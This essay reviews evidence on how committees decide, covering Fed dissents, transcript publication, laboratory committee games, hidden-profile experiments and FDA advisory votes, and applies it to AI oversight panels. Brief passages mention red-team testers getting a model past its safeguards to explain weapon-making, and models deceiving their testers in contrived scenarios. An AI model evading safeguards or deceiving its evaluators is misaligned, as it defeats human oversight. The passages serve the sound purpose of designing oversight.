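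This evidence counts more against Lacker's second conjecture, that members kept quiet about their worries, than against his first, that the Board selected like-minded people. If members had kept quiet, their unsigned forecasts should have varied more than their votes, while selecting like-minded people would have produced forecasts much like the actual ones. But most forecasters outside the Fed also expected low inflation in early 2021, so the Board could have chosen presidents at random from the profession and still had a committee that was mostly wrong. To do better, it would have needed members who expected high inflation, and nobody could be sure at the time that those economists were right.

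Inflation had already risen sharply by late 2021, so forecasting error is a weaker excuse for the members' silence then. In September, half of the participants expected a rate rise during 2022 and half did not, yet every vote that autumn was unanimous. Members can disagree about next year's rate and still agree about today's, so this shows only that the votes did not reflect all of the disagreement.

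### What happened when members learned of the transcripts

Ellen Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, used meeting transcripts to compare what members said about interest rates in Greenspan's time with how they voted. Members disagreed with his proposal about 30% of the time in discussion, but only about 7.5% of votes were dissents, so most of those who disagreed still voted with the chair.

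These records were candid because most members did not know about them. The staff taped each meeting to help write the minutes and kept the typed transcripts on file. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare how the committee talked before and after its members knew that outsiders would read their words.

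Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, recorded whether each member voiced agreement or disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. This matters more than a fall in dissenting votes would, because an objection raised during discussion can still change a colleague's mind.

Simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 could mislead, because the economy also changed in the 1990s. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, instead compares how newer and more experienced members changed. They reasoned that newer members had more to gain from impressing outsiders than members with established reputations, so if publication changed behavior, it should have changed newer members' behavior more. They used an algorithm that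 sorts words into topics to measure what each person talked about.

Newer members seem to have prepared better. When the committee discussed the economy, they covered more topics and cited more data. When it moved on to the interest rate, they spoke less and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Publication therefore improved the information members brought to the meeting but also made them more conformist.

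To compare the two effects, the three researchers measured a member's influence by whether colleagues later took up the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. However, this measure doesn't show whether members' ideas were correct, and a well-prepared statement can spread a mistaken one. An AI panel that wants better preparation without the conformity could publish members' written assessments and leave the discussion unrecorded.

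### Members who lived through inflation

Some differences in belief among central bankers come from their own lives. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (2021), Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan studied the Fed's committee members since 1951. They suspected that members gave extra weight to the inflation they had lived through, even though they could all read about the whole history of inflation.

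They calculated what inflation each member would expect if they had learned only from inflation during their own lifetime. Each new quarter changes a member's view of how inflation behaves, with a weight of about 3 divided by their age in quarters, which is about 1.9% for a 40-year-old and 1.1% for a 70-year-old. A burst of inflation therefore changes a younger member's forecast more, while an older member is slower to forget an earlier one.

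These calculated forecasts helped predict how members voted, how hawkish their speeches sounded, and how their inflation forecasts differed from their colleagues'. The average calculated forecast among the members present also helped explain the interest rate the committee chose, beyond what economic conditions would predict. Henry Wallich, for example, a governor from 1974 to 1986, had lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child. He dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the committee's history, and mostly for tighter policy.

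Here, unlike in the studies of the Bank of England, a feature visible on a CV does bring different beliefs. A committee with members of different ages or from different countries may start with a wider range of forecasts, although personal experience does not make any of those forecasts more accurate. Whether memories of high inflation help or mislead a member depends on whether high inflation returns. Nobody appointed to an AI panel has lived through an AI catastrophe, so members would have to draw on looser comparisons, such as a past industrial disaster or a technology scare that came to nothing.

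### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

Dissent returned to the Fed in the middle of 2025. The table gives the main cases.

| Meeting | Decision | Dissenters | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No change | Governors Waller and Bowman | A cut |
| October 2025 | Quarter-point cut | Governor Miran | A larger cut |
| | | Schmid (Kansas City) | No cut |
| December 2025 | Quarter-point cut | Governor Miran | A larger cut |
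| | | Schmid and Goolsbee (Chicago) | No cut |
| April 2026 | No change | Governor Miran | A cut |
| | | Hammack (Cleveland), Kashkari (Minneapolis) and Logan (Dallas) | No signal of future cuts |
| July 2026 | No change | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan | A rise |
| October 2026 | No change | Governor Cook and Hammack | A rise |

President Donald Trump, who publicly demanded lower rates, appointed Christopher Waller, Michelle Bowman and Stephen Miran as governors. These three cast all the dissents for lower rates in the table. The regional presidents, whom Trump did not appoint, dissented only in the other direction. Knowing who had appointed each dissenter was therefore enough to guess which way they would vote.

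That pattern does not prove that the three voted on Trump's orders, because a president who wants lower rates can nominate economists who sincerely think rates are too high. Miran strengthened the suspicion by joining the Board while on leave from his job as Trump's chief economic adviser. Waller had argued in July 2025 that the job market was weaker than it looked. His argument gained some support two days after the vote, when the government sharply revised down its figures for recent job growth.

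Bowman's record shows how easily a list of dissents can mislead. She dissented in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, because the committee cut rates by too much, and in July 2025, under Trump, because it did not cut at all. She voted for a quarter-point cut both times, but a list of her dissents can make her look like a hawk who became a dove when her party returned to power.

The best evidence that appointees don't simply obey the president who chose them came in September 2026. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously for its first interest rate rise in three years. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen to replace Powell as chair, voted for it, as did every other Trump appointee with a vote. Inflation had apparently become too clear a problem for anyone to dismiss easily. Appointees may lean towards the president's view when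 the evidence is mixed and abandon it when the evidence is strong. People with sincere but different starting beliefs would behave the same way.

The dissents of July 2026 fit an explanation based on beliefs. The dissenters wanted to raise rates because they feared that inflation would become entrenched (Revell, 2026, *Fed dissenters warn inflation could become entrenched without monetary policy tightening now*). The committee had left rates unchanged for five meetings in a row (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight*), although inflation was above target. The majority voted to raise rates in September, but it is still unclear whether the dissenters were right to want the rise earlier.

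Lisa Cook's vote in October was more surprising. Biden appointed her, and Trump has tried to fire her. Gioino (2026) reports in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* that it was Cook's first dissent since she joined the Board in 2022. Laura Ullrich, a former Richmond Fed economist, told Gioino that she had expected Beth Hammack's dissent after hearing her speak two weeks earlier, but not Cook's. A member's first dissent after four years is better evidence that something has changed her mind than another dissent from a frequent dissenter.

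Lacker's first conjecture implies that Hammack, Neel Kashkari, Lorie Logan and Jeff Schmid should have been unlikely to dissent, because they all became regional presidents after the Board had taken a larger part in the searches and none came from academic economics. Yet they dissented repeatedly once the right policy became less obvious. Warsh had called for a "good family fight" (Burns, 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*), but four members had already dissented in April under Powell, so they did not need a chair who welcomed argument. The lack of dissent in 2021 may have had more to do with what members believed at the time than with their backgrounds or how they were selected.

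### Committees in the laboratory

Blinder left the Fed in the 1990s thinking that committees were slow, and he and John Morgan designed games with known answers to test this. Their experiments and the later ones based on them compare groups with individuals. None varies how much the members' beliefs differ, so they cannot show whether a mixed group decides better than a like-minded one.

The first experiment in Blinder and Morgan's *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000) simulated an urn on a computer. The urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% red or 70% blue, and players had to say which. They started with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct answer, and lost one for each draw between the change and their guess. A hundred students, mostly from Princeton, played alone and in groups of five.

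Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups chose the right color 89.3% of the time, against 84.3% for individuals, and needed no more draws than individuals did. Groups probably took longer in clock time, but the researchers measured only how much evidence players used.

Condorcet's formula implies that a majority of five independent people, each right 84.3% of the time, should be right about 97% of the time. The groups achieved less than half of that improvement, probably because all five members watched the same draws. A run of blue balls from a mostly red urn would have misled all of them at once.

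In the second game, students set interest rates for a simulated economy over twenty quarters and lost points whenever unemployment or inflation missed its target. An unannounced shock pushed the economy off course early in the game. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups first moved rates in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

In both games, groups that needed unanimity scored about the same as groups that needed three votes out of five. Once three or four players agreed, the others usually gave in immediately, even when the rules let the majority go ahead without them. These players were strangers with a shared goal and little at stake. Members of an oversight body who expect a catastrophe would presumably be harder to win over.

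Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, repeated the rate-setting game with 170 students at the London School of Economics, who formed 34 committees of five. The computer set the rate at each committee's median vote. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. The gap is much wider than at Princeton partly because this game deducted four times as many points for the same miss.

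Part of the committees' advantage came from outvoting bad players. Some individuals scored far below zero, but a single extreme vote cannot move a median very far. Committees also scored about 13 points higher than their own median member did after the members went back to playing alone, which the researchers attribute to pooled judgment.

Committees whose members could discuss the decision did no better than those whose members could only see one another's anonymous votes. They scored 67 and 69 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. In a simple game, players may learn most of what others know from their votes, but they would learn much less if members held different evidence or had complicated reasons. An earlier trial with Bank of England staff had given a different result on discussion, so the finding may not extend to experts.

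The London team came closest to studying belief diversity. Before the game, players answered questions about how they thought the economy worked, such as how long a change in rates takes to affect inflation. They answered the same questions afterwards. The players whose first answers were furthest from the truth learned the most. But the team assigned players to committees at random and says its research does not address committee composition. A new experiment could use the same questionnaire to put similar players in some committees and dissimilar players in others, and compare the committees' scores.

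In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan tested the effects of group size and of having a leader on 252 Berkeley students. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four. The advantage fell to 1.3 points after adjusting for the members' average skill, and to about 1 point, which could be due to chance, after also adjusting for the best player's skill. Larger groups did slightly better mainly because they changed rates less often, and each change reduced their score. A wider spread of skill among the members made no difference, but that is not the same as a wider spread of beliefs.

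In half the groups, the player with the best solo score became the leader, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. These leaders had outscored the others by almost 11 points on average when playing alone, but their groups did no better than groups without a leader. Members' average skill predicted a group's score much better than the leader's skill did.

Blinder and Morgan warn against reading too much into this. Their leaders had ninety minutes with strangers who all wanted the same outcome and were arguably more alike than the members of some real committees. A Fed chair can spend years building authority over colleagues who may disagree about how much unemployment to accept to reduce inflation. The experiment shows that choosing the best player as leader adds little when everyone can speak freely, but it did not test what happens when a powerful chair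 makes people reluctant to speak.

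## Experiments on dissent, unshared information and polarised groups

Social psychologists have run experiments that vary how much group members disagree at the start. Most use a task called a hidden profile, in which members hold different facts and can find the right answer only by combining them. The laboratory experiments on interest-rate committees did not vary initial disagreement, and all committee members saw the same data.

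Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and every merit counts equally. A has four merits, and all three people know all four. B has six, so it is the better choice, but each person knows only two of them, and no two people know the same ones. Before they meet, each person knows four merits of A and two of B, and so prefers A. Voting or averaging their opinions would therefore give A, and they can only get to B by telling each other what they know.

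Discussion often fails, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person mentions any fact they know with a probability of 0.4, each merit of A, which all three people know, comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Each merit of B, which only one person knows, comes up 40% of the time. On average the group hears about 3.1 merits of A and 2.4 of B, even though nobody is stubborn or hiding anything. B's merits outnumber A's in the conversation only if people mention more than about 63% of what they know. On a panel of sixty, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact that only one member knows still comes up only if that member mentions it.

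### What groups fail to share

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, and the other two had four each. He was chosen by 83% of groups when every member read everything, compared with 18% when each member read only two of his good points but all of his bad ones.

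Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. When every member's facts favored the same rival, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. In groups with scattered facts, members remembered more of the winner's good points after discussion, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not significantly more of his faults. Seven of these groups chose the best candidate, and each had started with at least two members who already favored him.

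Later experiments have repeated the result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis covered 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts. Larger groups typically talked for longer but spent more of that time on facts everyone knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites the same meta-analysis as finding that groups tend to stay with whatever most members preferred beforehand. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the amount of unshared information groups discussed affected how well they chose, but the amount of shared information did not.

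An AI panel could easily fail in this way. Every member will have read the published test results, but perhaps only one knows how a company's unpublished tests went, and only one other understands how hard a particular virus is to culture. Appointing those two people does not guarantee that the panel will use what they know.

### Groups that start with different wrong answers

Stasser and Titus gave some groups facts that split the members between the two weaker candidates, expecting the disagreement to bring out the case for the third, who was the best. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts all pointed to one of the weaker candidates, a difference that could be due to chance.

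In that test, however, members who read different facts did not necessarily form different opinions, and at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of opinions that the design called for. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by asking people for their opinions before forming the groups. Everyone wanted the same outcome, so their opinions differed only because their beliefs did, which makes the experiment a fairly clean test of belief diversity.

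Students in Germany played a committee choosing a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only six attributes per candidate. The researchers chose these to make the best candidate look worst, with three good and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad. The students memorized the facts, named their choice and handed back their sheets. The researchers then put them into groups of three, told them that one candidate was clearly the best on the combined facts, and asked for a unanimous decision.

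| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, the third another | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, the third the right one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, the third the right one | 59% |
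| Every member had all the facts from the start | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups whose members held different wrong opinions succeeded 26% of the time overall (12 of 46 groups), compared with 7% (2 of 28) for groups whose members all held the same wrong opinion. This is the experiment's most surprising result but also its least secure, because the samples are small and the difference is only just statistically significant.

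The benefit of having one member who was right is much clearer. Groups with such a member succeeded 62% of the time, although that member had no more information than the others and could not prove the case alone. A majority vote would have failed in every group where the other two agreed on a wrong candidate. The amount of disagreement made no difference to success, as one dissenter facing two people who agreed helped about as much as three people with different opinions.

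In the video recordings, groups with some disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of these agreeing groups mentioned no facts at all, because its members compared their choices, found that they matched and stopped. Groups that disagreed also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's own choice. As a result, they said more about the best candidate, even when nobody had arrived in favor of him, and the amount they said about him largely explained their success.

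Schulz-Hardt and colleagues doubt that a longer meeting would achieve the same thing, because earlier experiments increased discussion without improving decisions. Members apparently have to become more open to unwelcome facts as well as talk for longer.

The researchers could not assign opinions at random. Only about one student in ten chose the best candidate from the misleading facts, and those students may have been better judges or better at arguing, which would exaggerate the benefit of having one of them in the group. This objection applies less to the comparison between groups in which everyone was wrong.

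The finding about different wrong answers also applies only when there are at least three options. If a panel is deciding only whether to restrict a model, any disagreement means some member is right, though nobody knows which. Disagreement among members who are all wrong could matter more when a panel chooses among several safeguards or tries to explain why a model behaved strangely.

### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

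An oversight body with no dissenters might ask a member to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether an assigned dissenter works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the procedure. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive and read arguments that appeared to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third also agreed in some sessions but argued for a high amount in others.

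Participants learned either that the dissenter believed the view they argued for or that the experimenter had asked them to argue for it. The arguments were identical, so any difference in response had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, whereas those who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides. In a follow-up, a sincere dissenter also prompted more and better solutions to a problem than a devil's advocate did, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate privately held the view.

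People can dismiss a devil's advocate as someone doing a job more easily than they can dismiss a colleague who accepts being unpopular for a view. But Nemeth's team measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct decision, and participants read scripts instead of arguing with a person. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise both points and cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions. Assigned dissent is probably better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent.

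*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job by text chat, some with the help of an AI chatbot. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member of each group had reason to favour the right candidate from the start. The chatbot did not know the candidates' attributes, but it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. Groups with the chatbot chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for unaided groups. The improvement was the same whether the chatbot wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

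The chatbot did all three jobs at once, so the experiment does not show that the devil's advocacy helped. Some of the gain may also reflect more agreement rather than better judgment, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a chatbot were much more likely to vote unanimously. Where the chatbot addressed the whole group, members revealed more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, but the average rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 out of six. An earlier large experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), found that an AI facilitator led groups to share more information without significantly improving their final choices. A panel could try such a tool cheaply, but the evidence that it improves decisions is mixed.

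### Political opponents who write together

Unlike the students in these experiments, who had no reason to distrust one another, political opponents often do, and they differ in values as well as beliefs. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied the editors of more than 230,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They placed each editor on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on how much the editor had written on pages about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured an article's polarization as the variance of its editors' positions, and its quality with an algorithm that sorts articles into Wikipedia's six grades.

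Articles with more polarized editors had higher grades on all three subjects, after adjusting for the article's length, the number of edits, and the number and experience of the editors. On political articles, one extra unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19. One unit is the difference between a team of identical editors and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all the editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size raises the odds by about 12%. For social issues and science, the same increase raises them by about 3%.

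Every Wikipedia article has a page where its editors argue about it. Polarized teams argued more on these pages, about fewer topics and in more varied words, but they were less abusive. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement to write from a neutral point of view. A balance of views within the team seems to have mattered. In a survey of editors, the bitterest conflicts involved a lone editor trying to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and these often ended with someone banned from editing. An AI panel with only one known skeptic or pessimist might have similar conflicts.

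Wikipedia resembles an expert panel in that opponents who want to influence readers have to agree on a text, because each topic has only one article. But the editors chose what to work on, and people willing to work with opponents may be better editors. Shi and colleagues accept that randomly assigned polarized teams might do no better than others. The measure of politics is also rough, with a correlation of only 0.35 with the party loyalties that 28 editors reported, and the algorithm grades how an article is written and structured, not whether its claims are true. The strongest lesson may be about the rules. These opponents worked under policies they all knew, with administrators who could lock a page, and a new panel would have to write such rules before its first serious argument.

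### Seeing other people's answers

Group members can also exchange views without arguing, by seeing one another's estimates. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich, who answered factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw the other students' answers, some saw only the average, and some saw nothing. Among those who saw other answers, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the collective estimate was no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that a crowd will cluster more tightly around a biased answer, which looks like agreement.

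In a 2019 study, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Republicans and Democrats factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, and showed each person the estimates of others from the same party. Both parties' estimates became more accurate and the gap between them shrank, contrary to theories of polarization, which predict that like-minded people will push one another further from the truth. Becker and Centola had also studied groups that mixed the two parties, and GW School of Media and Public Affairs' *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that exchange improved those groups' understanding too. So members did not need political opponents to learn from one another, though people in the same party still held a range of views. The experiments do not show whether mixed or single-party groups would do better in a direct comparison.

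A small example shows how such different results can arise. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 20. Their average is 30. If each person moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 20, 25 and 45. The spread shrinks but the average is still 30, much as in Zurich. By the error identity, the typical member is now closer to the truth, but the group's average is no closer. If the person at 20 is confident and keeps that estimate while the other two move, the average falls to about 28. Centola's team explains its results this way, since people with more accurate answers tended to revise them less.

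Suppose the person at 60 is an admired expert who does not move, and the others go halfway towards that estimate. The average rises to 45. Centola's earlier work found this problem too. In Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017), he says people learn from each other when everyone has equal influence, but that this can "go haywire" when the group has opinion leaders. But following the expert would have helped if the true value had been 50. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of concentrated influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

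A panel estimating an AI risk can't know in advance whether its most respected member is closer to the truth than the group's average. It can at least record each member's estimate privately before anyone speaks. This preserves the original spread of estimates and lets readers see whether members moved towards the evidence or towards one person's view.

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people doing tasks unrelated to politics preferred to consult others who shared their political views, even when someone else was more accurate. Members of an AI panel who know each other as "doomers" or "accelerationists" may likewise discount a good technical point because of who makes it.

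### A theorem about diversity and ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published the best-known mathematical argument for diverse groups, which holds that a diverse group can outperform a group of more able people. It concerns people searching for a solution rather than estimating a probability.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes Hong and Page's computer model, in which many possible solutions, each with a random value, lie around a circle. A simulated problem solver checks the solutions a few fixed distances ahead, for example 1, 5 and 9 places, and moves whenever it finds a better one. When it gets stuck, a teammate with different distances continues from the same spot, and the team stops once no member can improve the solution. Hong and Page found that teams picked at random did better than teams of the best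 individual solvers. The best solvers tended to use similar distances, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem for problems of this general type, which *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls "rugged landscape hill climbing problems". It makes these assumptions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and none ever moves to a worse one.
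- No solver always finds the best solution alone.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average performance.

In a large enough pool of randomly drawn solvers, which may include many copies of each type, a randomly picked team of a suitable size will outperform a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals.

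In the proof, the pool is big enough that the top performers are all copies of the single best type, so ten of them get stuck exactly where one would. A large random team almost certainly includes every type, so someone can improve on each solution until the team reaches the best one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to empty because its assumptions guarantee that the random team will succeed and that the clones will sometimes fail. She also argued that the random teams won in the simulations because of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain their success, since the teams succeed because their members search in different ways, regardless of how they were picked.

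Thompson seems right about the theorem. No real committee chooses between a team of identical experts and a team that can always make progress. The simulations are harder to dismiss, but the advantage of diversity in them depends on the kind of problem, as Singer, Patrick Grim and others found when they changed the model so that nearby solutions had similar values. In the original model the values are random, so a solver who does well on one problem has learned little that helps with the next. On smoother problems skill carries over, and teams of the best solvers can win. The model shows that a diverse team can beat a team of individually better people, but not that it usually will.

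In AI oversight, the assumption that everyone agrees on values fits the testing of a model's safeguards quite well. Testers can try very different ways around the safeguards, and once one of them gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, everyone can see that the method worked. A tester who is mediocre alone may find what five excellent but similar testers missed. The assumption fits badly when a panel estimates the probability of a catastrophe, because if one member says 1% and another says 30%, they have no agreed way to check which estimate is better.

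### How far a real panel resembles these groups

AI oversight most closely resembles these experiments in how information is scattered. Córdova and colleagues mention the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found that different US agencies held clues to the plot but none put them all together. Evidence about AI is similarly scattered among companies, testers and intelligence services. Disagreement can make people more willing to speak, but some panel members may be legally barred from sharing what they know.

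Laboratory tasks also have answers that can be worked out from the facts. The pilot's attributes were all true and about equally important, so adding them up was enough. Stasser and Titus cautioned that facts the group did not hold might favor someone other than their "best" candidate. Members of an AI panel may share every fact and still disagree about what the facts mean, for example whether a model that deceives its testers in a contrived scenario would also deceive people in ordinary use. Much of their work is estimating probabilities from facts, which hidden-profile experiments hardly test.

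The German students had little at stake: nine euros each and, if their group was right, a chance to win a music CD voucher. They met once and had no employer to please. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often compete as well as cooperate, and they found that competing members withheld information only they had. A panelist whose company or research field would suffer from a restriction has a much stronger reason to withhold information. But people who meet for years can learn who knows what, and research reviewed in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) found that this improves coordination.

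A lasting body also can't choose its members by their opinions on a single question, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did, because members who disagree about one model may agree about the next. For such bodies, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest finding substitutes for built-in disagreement. They cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups with a norm of critical discussion did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus. A chair can set such a norm whoever the members are. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that it may work partly by bringing out existing disagreements, in which case it would help less on a panel whose members all think alike.

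## How US drug advisory committees vote and who sits on them

In August 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, changed how its advisory committees vote but left their members in place. This came close to an experiment on committees of real experts. The FDA also publishes full transcripts of the committees' meetings, so researchers can compare what members said and how they voted under both rules, and can sometimes check how the drugs turned out.

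The FDA decides many applications alone and calls a committee for difficult or controversial ones. A committee usually has about eleven members, whom the FDA appoints for four years, and it can add temporary members with special expertise. Most members are physicians or researchers, but a consumer representative also votes, and sometimes a patient representative does too. At a public meeting that usually lasts a day, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) and the FDA's staff present evidence, and members question them. The members then discuss set questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They vote yes or no, or abstain, and explain their votes. The FDA makes the final decision.

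### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on admitted they had hoped not to go first. Later voters had an easier task because they had heard the earlier votes, but this could also make their own votes less informative.

Suppose the evidence that everyone has read gives a drug a 60% chance of being safe. Each member also forms a private judgment, which is right 70% of the time. Members vote in turn, and each votes yes if the drug then seems more likely safe than not. If the first member has doubts, they put the chance at 39% and vote no. If the first member has a good impression, they vote yes. A second member with doubts then weighs them against that vote, the two cancel out, and the chance returns to 60%, so the second member votes yes too. The third member knows the second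 would have voted yes either way, so they learn nothing from that vote and face the same calculation as the second. A committee of eleven could vote 11–0 for a drug that ten of its members privately doubted.

If the drug is unsafe, the first member wrongly votes yes 30% of the time, and everyone else follows. If all eleven voted at once on their own judgment, a majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

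The FDA cited this kind of risk when it told committees to vote simultaneously. Members raised their hands together at first, and in later years pressed electronic buttons, explaining their votes only afterwards. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, compared 10,466 votes from before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 48% to 29%.

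That fall could have had other causes, such as harder cases, so the two economists built a model to isolate herding. It estimates how accurate members' private judgments are, how sure members must be before they vote yes, and how likely they are to take account of earlier votes. Simultaneous votes help estimate the first two, because members can't copy each other. The sequence of votes under the old rule then helps estimate the third.

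Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but this usually did not change their vote. They estimate that about 9% of votes under the old rule, when members voted in turn, were herd votes, in which members went against their own private judgment. On a committee of eleven, that is about one vote per question. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%), even though the FDA invites them for their special expertise. In the simulations, voting in turn performed especially badly when members' private information was poor, as it probably would be on an AI panel.

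Other evidence suggests that herding explains only a small part of the agreement. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, studied six committees and found that unanimous votes fell from 45% of 38 questions to 36% of 83, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of questions on which at least three-quarters of members agreed went from 69% to 71%. They argue that most of the agreement came from the evidence. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of one medical device panel who voted later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what herding would produce. But that study looked only at meetings with a split vote, so it left out any in which everyone followed the first voter.

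Another problem Urfalino and Costa found with voting aloud was that members could attach conditions to their answers. In 2006 a committee considered whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. Four members said yes, but only for the short period the trial had covered. A fifth member asked whether the vote was "yes" for the short term and "no" for the long term. The chair insisted on a plain answer, and that member voted no. The official count was 8–7 against, although these five members apparently held the same view.

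### What members say before they vote

The new rule also seems to have changed the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyzed 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The researchers used software that places words with similar meanings near each other, and measured how widely each meeting's words were spread. After the change, discussions covered a wider range of subjects, and members directed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally.

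The researchers argue that members who expect to hear colleagues' votes and reasons before voting can stay quiet during the discussion. Under simultaneous voting, they have to ask colleagues for their views beforehand. In the researchers' analysis, broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes, which suggests that simultaneous voting did more than stop members from copying each other.

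This is also one of the few studies of committees that compares recommendations with later events. Of the 70 drugs that committees recommended under the old rule and the FDA approved, companies or the agency later withdrew 6 over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new rule. Among drugs first sold without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of the 43 reviewed under the old rule later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under the new rule. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

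Newer drugs have had less time for problems to appear. After the researchers adjusted for this, the fall in boxed warnings remained significant but the fall in withdrawals did not. Every committee changed its rule on the same date, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during the same period. The researchers could not count good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, because those rarely reach the market. Even so, a panel could adopt simultaneous voting at almost no cost.

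Who sat on a committee also mattered, though apparently less than how it voted. Discussions were broader when members came from more professions, but by the study's estimates, doubling the number of professions went with only about a seventh of the increase in breadth that followed the new voting rule. Discussions were also broader when members had served together before, perhaps because they were less afraid of looking foolish.

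Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, looked more directly at differences among members. They used meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how sure members had to be that a product was safe and effective before voting for it. This threshold varied far more from one product to another than among members judging the same product. In simulations, replacing the members with government scientists or with people from leading research institutions often improved recommendations slightly, but the effects differed between committees. Removing discussion from the simulated meetings reduced the chance of a correct recommendation by more than 10 percentage points in eight of the fifteen committees.

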